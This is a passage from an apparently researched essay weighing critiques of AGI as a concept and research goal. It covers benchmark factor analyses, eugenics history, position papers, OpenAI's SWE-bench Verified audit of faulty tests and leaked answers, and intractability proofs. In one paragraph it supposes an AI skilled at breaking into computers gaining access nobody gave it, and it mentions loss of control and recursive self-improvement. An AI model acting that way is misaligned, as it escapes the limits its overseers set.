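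Both sides use a poor measure of generality. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would count as a Turing machine, but it could not learn to do anything unless somebody programmed it. LeCun's side measures human ability against all possible problems, the same set the no-free-lunch theorem uses, and almost all of them are noise. A more informative measure would be how many different real-world tasks a system can learn with a realistic amount of practice. By this measure, people are much more general than a chess program and somewhat more general than a chimpanzee, and a machine could be more general than people.

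Goldfeder and colleagues regard such limited generality as a contradiction. They object to Chollet's description of human intelligence as general only in a limited sense, and they classify his definition, along with several others, as inconsistent. But the word "general" is nearly always limited by its context. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness but isn't expected to provide services unrelated to medicine. Their objection to definitions that use human ability as the standard is stronger, because these definitions leave out valuable tasks that no person can do. This is a reason to choose a wider standard, but it doesn't show that generality is meaningless.

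### Intelligence as a value-laden concept

If generality is relative to the tasks that arise in the world, somebody has to decide which tasks count and how much. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with the idea of a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, but somebody would still have to decide what is important.

Critics such as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that intelligence is a value-laden concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes and judges it. This is hard to deny, because most accounts of intelligence give more weight to playing chess than to calming a frightened child, and no experiment could show that this weighting is right. So no definition of general intelligence is neutral. But this doesn't necessarily mean that a person who claims to have measured general intelligence has only measured how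 far a machine matches their own preferences.

That last step does not follow, and "health" is the standard counterexample. Calling someone healthy is partly a judgement that their condition is good, but doctors still measure health. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The share of American adults with the condition rose from about 32% to about 46%, although nobody's blood pressure had changed. Choosing the threshold required a value judgement, because the cardiologists had to weigh the strokes they might prevent against the cost and side effects of treatment. But the readings did not depend on the threshold, and they help to predict strokes wherever it is set. Similarly, Astra's score on a mathematics test is the same whether or not one thinks mathematics should count towards AGI.

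The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, who writes about the science of well-being, calls such statements "mixed claims". She argues that they can be objective as long as researchers state the values they contain and let others challenge them. Medicine often meets this condition, though sometimes only after a long struggle. The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder only in 1973, after years of protest and contrary research.

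In medicine, doctors, patients, insurers and regulators argue in public about who counts as ill, and the bodies that set the thresholds do not usually sell the treatment. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own definition of AGI and can revise it. The argument that AGI is a value-laden concept is therefore strong as a complaint about who decides what counts as AGI, though critics who want more people involved in that decision seem to accept that there is something to decide.

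### Factor analyses of benchmark scores

Health is also a useful concept because many of its signs are correlated. Researchers have borrowed a method from psychology to test whether the abilities of AI models are correlated too.

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, explained it. One way to measure how far a set of scores follows the pattern is to find the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much as possible of the differences (the variance) between test-takers. This sum is the first principal component. If there are k tests and every pair has a correlation of r, the first component holds this share of the variance:

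(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For five uncorrelated tests, the share is 20%, or one test's worth. It rises to 60% if every pair correlates at 0.5, and to 84% at 0.8. Factor analysis, a related family of methods, estimates one or more hidden abilities from the same correlations.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied this approach to models from the website Hugging Face. They began with 3,862 models, many of them near copies of one another, and narrowed these to 591 reasonably distinct ones. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. The correlations between the tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

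Ilić and Gignac found that a statistical model with a general factor and one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge, fitted the scores. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but that model failed, and a model with only a general factor fitted poorly. They warned that their tests did not cover spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, which may have made the general factor look stronger than it is. They called this factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what an AI model has learned in training.

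Later research has mostly found a strong common factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026) reported 79% for a set of recent frontier models. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, although up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90%, but used only 19 models and five tests. The lowest share is in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research institute Epoch AI, where the first component explained about half of the variance in a more varied collection of benchmarks.

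But models do not always differ along a single dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar analysis of eight safety tests. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while the best solution had three factors. Two of these, how strictly a model refuses requests and how truthful it is, were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The single strong factor in ability tests is therefore a finding about those tests, since the statistics do not produce one from every set of scores.

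| Study | Data | Share of variance held by the strongest factor | Factors in the preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 ability tests | 66% | One general, one narrower |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 ability tests | 75% | One |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models in 2026 | 79% | One |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 ability tests | 90% | One |
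| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% | One, plus a borderline second |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 models, 8 safety tests | 47% | Three |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Some studies of ability also reached different results. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the conflict with Ilić and Gignac partly to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. They chose a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, and found that changes that improve a model on one benchmark can coincide with a decline on another.

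### What a common factor proves

These results contradict the claim that a test of general ability has nothing to measure. A model's scores on a few benchmarks are a good guide to its scores on others, so it is reasonable to summarise them in a single number, as Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index, which now combines 41 benchmarks.

The reason the scores correlate is less clear. Time explains some of the pattern, but not most of it. In a test of children aged 4 to 16, vocabulary would correlate with running speed because older children are better at both. Comparing models released years apart has the same effect, and Epoch AI warns that this inflates the correlations in its own data. Krakauer removed the effect by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The five tests still had an average correlation of 0.71, and the common factor's share fell from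 90% to 77%.

Overlap between tests may also explain the common factor. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such a factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills, each test draws on a random 60 of them, and a test-taker's score is the number of those 60 they have. Any two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Language models trained on much the same text, and tested on questions that draw on it, could easily show this pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* accepts part of this explanation, since it treats the strength of its common factor as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

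Companies could also produce the pattern by working on everything at once. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers have to improve each ability separately but do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were good at long computer tasks but weak at vision and mathematics for their overall level. Anthropic had concentrated on software agents, and the benefit apparently did not carry over to everything else. Epoch AI says the component was only borderline significant, so this is weak evidence.

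Krakauer goes further and argues that the general factor is declining. It accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 and 77% among those released in the following six months, but each figure comes from only seven models. The figure for later models on four tests is 64%, but it comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few for a statistical test. None of his tests confirmed a second factor.

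Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and finds that the remaining correlations are mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off between abilities, but the subtraction itself produces much of the effect. When five tests contribute about equally to the common factor, the remainders for each model have to roughly cancel out, so their correlations will average about −0.25 in almost any data. More interestingly, competition mathematics and graduate-level science remain positively correlated after the subtraction, as do school arithmetic and programming. This suggests at least two narrower groups of abilities.

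More fundamentally, these methods only detect differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-ability test. A test on which every model scores zero contributes nothing to a factor analysis, so models can show a very strong general factor while completely lacking an ability that people take for granted. The factor also describes models, not people. Most people find simple visual puzzles easy and would do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while for years language models did well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles. A single scale that ranks models well may therefore be a poor guide to how they compare with people.

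Even among AI models, a single scale ranks ability more reliably than it measures the gaps between models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares the Capabilities Index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The size of each step depends on the assumptions built into the scale, which matters when people extend a trend line to predict a date for AGI.

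Most definitions of AGI require a system that can do many different things, whether or not a common factor underlies those abilities. The decathlon is likewise a coherent sport, even though the shot put and the 1,500 metres need quite different bodies. If Epoch AI's contingent world is the real one, companies will have to build each ability separately, which will take more work and money, but a system that had them all would still qualify as AGI.

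### Race science and the history of intelligence testing

The study of general intelligence has historical ties to eugenics. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted to measure inherited ability and developed the idea of correlation while studying heredity. Spearman built on his work. In the United States, Lewis Terman, who created the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, campaigned for eugenics. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue that AGI inherits this tradition, because people who claim to build general intelligence assume that minds can be placed on one scale of worth. There is some basis for this connection, since Goertzel himself noted that the term AGI recalled the "g factor" of IQ research.

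Their best-known example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft's 2023 paper on GPT-4. Its first version took its definition of intelligence from an editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which 52 researchers signed. The Wall Street Journal published it in December 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, a book that discussed racial differences in IQ and suggested that genes might partly explain them. Gottfredson wrote that Black and white Americans had different average IQs, but that there was no definitive explanation for the difference. Her definition describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience, and it does not mention race. Microsoft's researchers removed the citation after critics pointed out the definition's source.

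The paper's experiments did not depend on the citation, so the change had no effect on whether GPT-4 could solve a new mathematics problem. But the episode does support the narrower criticism that a team making a very large claim about general intelligence took its definition from a newspaper editorial, apparently without considering what else was in it. Researchers in this area also still rely on a literature in which the same people studied the ability to reason and the ranking of races. Both Krakauer and Ilić and Gignac cite Arthur Jensen, a leading authority on g who also argued that genes probably explain part of the gap between Black and white Americans.

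### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a historical argument about the goal of AGI as well as the concept. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (First Monday, 2024), they group together seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these look forward to technology transforming or replacing human beings, and Gebru and Torres argue that people from these overlapping communities started and funded much of the race to build AGI.

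The main link to eugenics is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the term in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Gebru and Torres regard the modern movements as a second wave of eugenics, which aims to enhance individuals rather than control who has children. They see AGI as its latest instrument. They also cite personal connections. Goertzel, for example, wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*.

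Most published replies dispute the grouping. In 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the TESCREAL label joins philosophies with incompatible beliefs, resembles a conspiracy theory, and ignores left-wing traditions of thinking about technology and the future. Ozy Brennan similarly argued in the magazine Asterisk in 2024 that Torres treats the movements as a single bloc and takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context. These critics are not neutral either, since Hughes is a transhumanist and Asterisk has close ties to effective altruism, but the differences they describe are real. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets, and some of the Rationalists most closely associated with AGI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, want to stop it from being built.

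The history is also incomplete. In 1950 Alan Turing was writing about machines that could think, and in the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw called one of their programs the General Problem Solver. The ambition to build a general machine intelligence is therefore older than most of the seven movements. Gebru and Torres are more persuasive about the recent past, when some of these communities supplied money, staff and ideas to the companies now pursuing AGI.

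Even if critics' history of the concept were entirely right, rejecting general intelligence because of where it came from would commit the genetic fallacy. Galton, a eugenicist, developed correlation, and Karl Pearson, also a eugenicist, gave his name to the coefficient that Krakauer uses, as do Ilić and Gignac. The coefficient works equally well for crop yields and hospital waiting times. A critic who rejected general intelligence because of its origins would also have to reject the statistics that other critics use to argue that it doesn't exist.

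But an idea's origin can be a reason for suspicion when people have no other grounds for believing it. For general ability in AI models, the factor analyses provide independent evidence that anyone can repeat. The origin also matters when an idea still serves its original purpose. The critics have a stronger case here, since IQ tests were used to rank people and decide who deserved opportunities, and a company that describes its product as smarter than most workers may encourage employers to think of workers in the same way. The history can at most suggest where to look for evidence of this, which would have to come from what companies and employers do now.

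### Vagueness and incoherence

A concept is incoherent if its conditions contradict one another, so that nothing could satisfy them, as with "the largest prime number". It is vague if it has borderline cases as well as clear ones, as "bald" and "adult" do. Of the arguments against the concept of AGI, only the no-free-lunch theorem could show incoherence. It applies only to a definition that requires a system to beat every alternative on average across all possible problems, which no one building AGI is trying to do. Disputes about values and about the number of separate abilities affect which systems count as AGI and how many are borderline.

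Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area, whose edges become blurry only as a traveler gets close. A driver leaving Chicago needs to know that the Bay Area is to the west, and can worry later about whether Santa Cruz is part of it. On this view, people could sensibly use the term AGI for decades to describe where research was going, even though nobody had agreed on what would count as getting there.

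Irving was responding to an article by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argues that the term has become almost useless, for reasons compatible with his comparison. She writes that the differences between definitions once seemed as if they might not matter much in practice. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Because the abilities of current models are uneven, a model may now meet one definition years before another.

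The border region is therefore wide, and Astra is inside it by most of the definitions that can be applied. Irving's comparison is a good defence of using the word AGI for a distant goal, but a much weaker defence of announcing that the goal has been reached, because that is when the boundary's position matters most.

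## The case against AGI as a goal for research

Irving's driver has settled on one destination, the Bay Area. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) doubt that a whole research field should have a single goal. The paper has sixteen authors, some of them at Google and the AI company Hugging Face. It appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, as a position paper, which presents an argument instead of new results.

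The paper describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. It claims that talk of AGI makes each one worse, not that AGI created them. The strength of its case therefore depends largely on how much worse, but the paper doesn't measure this, for example by comparing research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't.

### Unclear goals

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. The paper's example is the growing use of "AGI" in magazine articles and company explainers, which makes the term familiar and hides how little researchers agree about what to build. The paper points out that people also disagree about privacy and fairness. Computer scientists have proved that a risk score generally cannot meet two common definitions of fairness at once if the outcome it predicts is more common in one group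 than another. Many researchers now state which definition of fairness they are using, and they still use the word. In the slides for their talk, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that "contested ideas aren't a problem, unless people ignore these tensions". The illusion of consensus is a good reason for researchers to define AGI, but a weaker reason to give it up as a goal.

"Presuming value-neutrality" means presenting a goal as purely technical when it contains political, social or ethical choices. The paper's example is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Because intelligence is a value-laden concept, any definition of AGI can make this mistake, and so can definitions of human intelligence. The paper also criticises two psychologists who argued in 2019 that human intelligence should be defined purely statistically because cultural definitions of it vary.

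AGI contributes more directly to "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system handles, the variety of data it accepts, and whether it copes with data it did not see in training. They cite Paolo and colleagues, who noted in 2024 that most papers do not define generality even when their argument depends on it. They also cite Gebru and Torres's point that engineers normally test a product under standard operating conditions, which do not exist for a product that is supposed to work in any environment.

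A hospital that buys a chatbot to summarise discharge letters needs to know how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong. If the supplier has tested only its general ability, the hospital has to test for these errors itself. But a company with no interest in AGI can also leave such testing to its customers, because one product for every customer is cheaper to make than many specialised ones.

### Incentives and exclusion

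The "goal lottery" occurs when researchers adopt a goal because of luck, circumstances or incentives, without enough scientific, engineering or social reason. The term echoes Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", in which an approach can win because it suits the available chips. For example, deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips that did many calculations in parallel had become widely available.

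Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's definition of AGI as an example, because it reduces a complicated choice about what to build to economic value. Another example is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks, which bring money and reputation even when they are a poor guide to how a model performs in use. The paper is also sceptical of Chollet's ARC benchmarks, which are partly meant to encourage a wider range of approaches. It predicts that media attention will turn them into one more leaderboard. Coverage of Astra's launch gives this some support, since many outlets compared scores from two different harnesses.

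However, the trap is older than the current race for AGI. The paper's historical example is the long neglect of neural networks while the AI industry put its money into expert systems. For much of that time, people who wanted AGI were a small and unfashionable group. The history is therefore a better argument for funding several approaches at once, including AGI, than for excluding AGI.

"Normalized exclusion" means leaving affected communities and other disciplines out of decisions about what AI research is for. In 2015 people found that image recognition software had labelled Black people as gorillas, and the paper notes that the problem persisted in products from Google, Apple and Meta more than eight years later. That failure came from narrow image classifiers, so AGI cannot have caused it. The paper argues more convincingly that people who claim to be building a replacement for human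 intelligence often ignore what psychologists and cognitive scientists have learned about it. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, since they took their ten abilities from psychology.

Cost also excludes people, because current attempts to build AGI rely on enormous amounts of computing power that even the best universities cannot afford. This gives a few companies a great deal of influence over what the field works on. The paper also says that these companies often publish preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, and that readers then treat them as established science. Exclusion by cost is probably the clearest case of AGI making an existing problem worse, because the goal justifies spending that an ordinary product might not. But even without that goal, companies would still buy many of the same chips if customers preferred larger models.

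### The bad-science trap and the SWE-bench audit

The remaining trap, "supercharging bad science", is the most serious charge for a research field. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe three ways in which a vague goal damages research:

- Researchers cannot show that a test measures the right thing if they have not said what the right thing is.
- They confuse science with engineering, so they present a system that works as if it confirmed a hypothesis.
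- They explore data without a prediction and then write up what they found as if they had predicted it.

The paper's example is a 2022 study that described a model's ability to link particular objects to a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination". The word suggests a human faculty, but the study did not show that the model had anything like it.

A recent audit offers a test of this argument. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three software engineers checked each problem, and developers soon began quoting scores on it whenever they launched a model.

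In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
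| Tests too narrow, so that they reject correct fixes | 35.5% | A test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions |
| Tests too wide, so that they check for unrequested work | 18.8% | A test covers three bugs, but the model receives a description of only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 found hard, and faulty problems are likely to be hard. But the 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full set, so a model that fixed every bug but never passed a faulty test would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

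OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. The faulty tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so nobody can say how accurate an 80.9% score was.

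The audit confirms that AI researchers can rely on a bad measurement for a long time, in this case about 18 months, but it gives much less support to the idea that AGI is to blame. Repairing a known bug is about as specific as a research goal gets, and the benchmark still went wrong because its tasks were public and good tests are hard to write. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were broken too.

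But the specific goal did help the auditors find the faults. An engineer who sees that a rejected fix works can conclude that the test is faulty. No one could audit a test of AGI this way without first deciding what a general intelligence would do. The trap is therefore real in a weaker form, in which a vague goal makes bad measurements harder to detect.

### Would a better definition be enough?

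Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI researchers describe their goals in highly specific terms, pursue many goals by many methods, and spread computing power more evenly between them. They also recommend giving users, people affected by AI, data workers and experts from other fields a say in choosing the goals. But they accept that a problem like climate change may need a unifying goal.

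Someone could accept much of this and still want to keep AGI as the goal, with a better definition. The paper concedes that someone might deal with the traps without giving up that goal. It says that the levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues arguably reduce the illusion of consensus and could be seen as reducing the presumption of value-neutrality too. It still rejects the alternative, for three reasons.

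The paper first argues that AGI conflicts with having multiple, specific goals, because people often choose it to give the whole field a single vision. This is a fair objection to making AGI the only goal, or the one that gets most of the computing power, but not to one laboratory working on AGI while others work on weather forecasting. It also does not show that AGI has to be vague, since the ten-ability score is specific, though it may be a poor definition.

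The paper also argues that a better definition would not remove the hype. The words "intelligence" and "generality" suggest something useful for almost everything, so companies and campaigners can attach whatever hopes or fears suit them to AGI, however carefully researchers define it. This is the strongest of the three reasons, and later events support it. Several careful definitions were available when Brockman welcomed the "AGI era", and he did not choose one. But researchers probably could not stop the hype by dropping the term. Dario Amodei avoids "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI" instead, but his predictions are no more modest.

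Finally, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that a quest for AGI makes people lose sight of human needs. If the field wants a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal fails their own test of being specific. It also seems unlikely to restrain hype, since OpenAI's charter already promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity. They reply in advance that there are established ways to check whether a product serves its users, and that democratic deliberation could settle disagreements about what counts as a benefit. Both proposals are reasonable, but researchers could apply them to AGI as well.

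Together, these reasons justify a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. AGI is a poor goal for a whole field to use in deciding how to spend its money and judge its results. The paper does not show that AGI is a bad goal for some researchers to pursue, and it does not address what safety researchers want from the concept.

### AGI as a milestone

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center publicised a different objection in May 2025. In *AGI is not a milestone*, now on their site AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that disagreement about the definition of AGI is "a symptom, not the disease". People are interested in AGI because of its expected effect on the world, they argue, but nobody can determine that effect by examining the system alone.

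They compare AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because it undeniably worked and had immediate consequences. They expect neither to be true of AGI. Companies would still have to design useful products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments would have to adapt laws. With electricity, computers and the internet, this took decades. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the economy changed so much because the growth lasted.

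Narayanan and Kapoor find a different flaw in each of three kinds of AGI definition. A definition based on impact, like the one in OpenAI's charter, describes the state of the world more than the system. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. A definition based on internal workings, such as whether the system really understands causes, is very difficult to test. A definition based on benchmark performance encourages developers to raise the score without making the system more useful.

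They also separate capability, which is how well a system solves a given task, from power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that because people decide how much power to give a system, no level of capability makes loss of control inevitable. This is the weakest part of the essay. The distinction works for a chess program, but a system that is very good at breaking into computers might gain access that nobody gave it, and in that case its power depends on its capability.

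Narayanan and Kapoor make one exception, for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. They accept that they could be wrong about it and that it might have sudden effects. They want early-warning systems for it, but note that a system could meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or the reverse. So even someone who expects a sudden change has a reason to watch for self-improvement itself rather than for AGI.

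Brockman's announcement fits their main prediction fairly well, since no contract depended on it any longer. But their long-term argument, that AI will spread through the economy over decades, will take years to test. Meanwhile, the two have worked on a more specific target. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they helped write a paper that proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. The difference matters to a business because an agent that gets nine invoices in ten right is much easier to use if its mistakes are predictable.

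### What researchers thought in March 2025

Some critics opposed AGI as a goal because they doubted that the field was on course to reach it. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

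Other answers suggest that many respondents shared the critics' priorities without wanting to forbid the research. Asked to choose, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. But 70% disagreed that research aimed at AGI should stop until there were full mechanisms for safety and control. Only 36% of respondents answered another group of questions. Of those, 79% disagreed that the public perception of AI's capabilities matched reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. The last figure is evidence that many researchers recognised something like the goal lottery in their own field, though people annoyed by hype may have been more likely to choose those questions.

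The survey dates from a time when models were much weaker. The best AI systems scored in single digits on ARC-AGI-2 when it appeared in the same month, far below Astra's 95.0%. Anyone who answered "very unlikely" because they expected progress to stall soon was wrong.

It is harder to say whether the 76% were wrong about the question itself. Much of the later progress came from training models to reason at length and use tools. Such models already existed in early 2025, so a respondent could have counted this training as scaling up a current approach, but could also have counted it as a new approach. Astra is also an AGI by some definitions and not by others, so there is no agreed result to check the forecast against.

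### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that AGI is out of reach. Such a proof would be a much stronger reason to give up the goal than a survey. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, and therefore that a machine with human-like intelligence is possible in principle. But they argue that no one could produce such a machine by training it on data, because the problem is computationally intractable, meaning that the work required grows explosively as the problem gets larger. For example, a problem of size n that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps when n is 100, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, more than any computer could finish.

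The argument begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real one. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, with no errors in the data, and can use any machine learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies this condition with a reasonable probability:

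Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that can be described in n bits, drawn from a distribution D that represents human behaviour. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in situation s. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by choosing at random, and ε(n) is a small margin, such as 1/n², that must not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show any of five, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², Dr. Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 5.01% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call her task AI-by-Learning.

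They prove that it is intractable by linking it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. This problem provides example inputs, each with an answer of 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to decide which is true. Results that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 imply that this task is intractable.

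Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each input as a situation and each answer as a behaviour, and test the resulting program on new examples. If the program did clearly better than chance, a perfect program would have to exist, because otherwise no short program could do so. If many attempts produced no such program, a perfect program would almost certainly not exist. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so she cannot have such a method.

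van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims that AGI is inevitable are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also reject building a mind piece by piece, because if engineers could make the pieces and join them efficiently, they would have solved the original problem.

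The most important objection, from Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that the argument uses the distribution D in two senses. In the passage introducing Dr. Ingenia, D is a record of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including data from a cryptographic function designed to look random. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on such data, and then it would be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance. On this reading, the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable pattern, which computer scientists have accepted in broad terms since the 1980s.

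Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step of the proof stays the same if ImageNet labels replace human behaviour, so the proof would show that no computer can learn to classify the photographs. A neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

One could repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so records of human behaviour include the hard patterns too. Guerzhoy replies that working memory is limited, and that the written steps would make the pattern easier to learn if they were in the data. Leaving the steps out can make the pattern impossible to learn for reasons that have little to do with human intelligence, just as no one can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key.

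The objection also undermines the claim that the real problem is at least as hard as the one in the theorem. Perfect data makes Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but requiring her method to work on any distribution may make it much harder. The no-free-lunch argument against general intelligence has a similar weakness, because it too relies on patterns that nobody needs to learn.

Existing models give another reason to doubt that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. The theorem requires performance only slightly better than chance, and language models do far better than chance at continuing a long passage of human writing. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is a small part of human behaviour and that a model may still fail in most situations. But they also apply their conclusion to language, so the success of language models is a problem for their argument.

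None of this proves that human-like intelligence can be learned efficiently, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. His objection has since been published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds that arguments of this kind depend on unproven assumptions, such as the widely held belief that P is not equal to NP (roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check). It also argues that if producing human-level intelligence were intractable, natural processes on Earth would have been extremely unlikely to produce human beings. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks no physical process could produce such intelligence efficiently, but it is not a direct counterexample to the theorem, because evolution did not produce intelligence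 by copying examples of human behaviour.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues, without relying on this proof, that AGI is mathematically impossible because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. It discounts rising benchmark scores on the grounds that models have seen the answers, the tests are faulty and developers optimise for the score. The SWE-bench audit confirms the first two complaints for one benchmark. But a faulty test only makes it harder to tell how capable current models are, so the claim that no future system could succeed needs separate support.

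## The case for AGI as a target for safety research

Safety researchers mostly use the concept of AGI to describe a hazard, which they can do without the whole field adopting it as a goal. They need some idea of how capable AI could become, even if they disagree about what counts as AGI, just as a city planning for floods needs some idea of how high the water could rise, even if its engineers disagree about what counts as a major flood.

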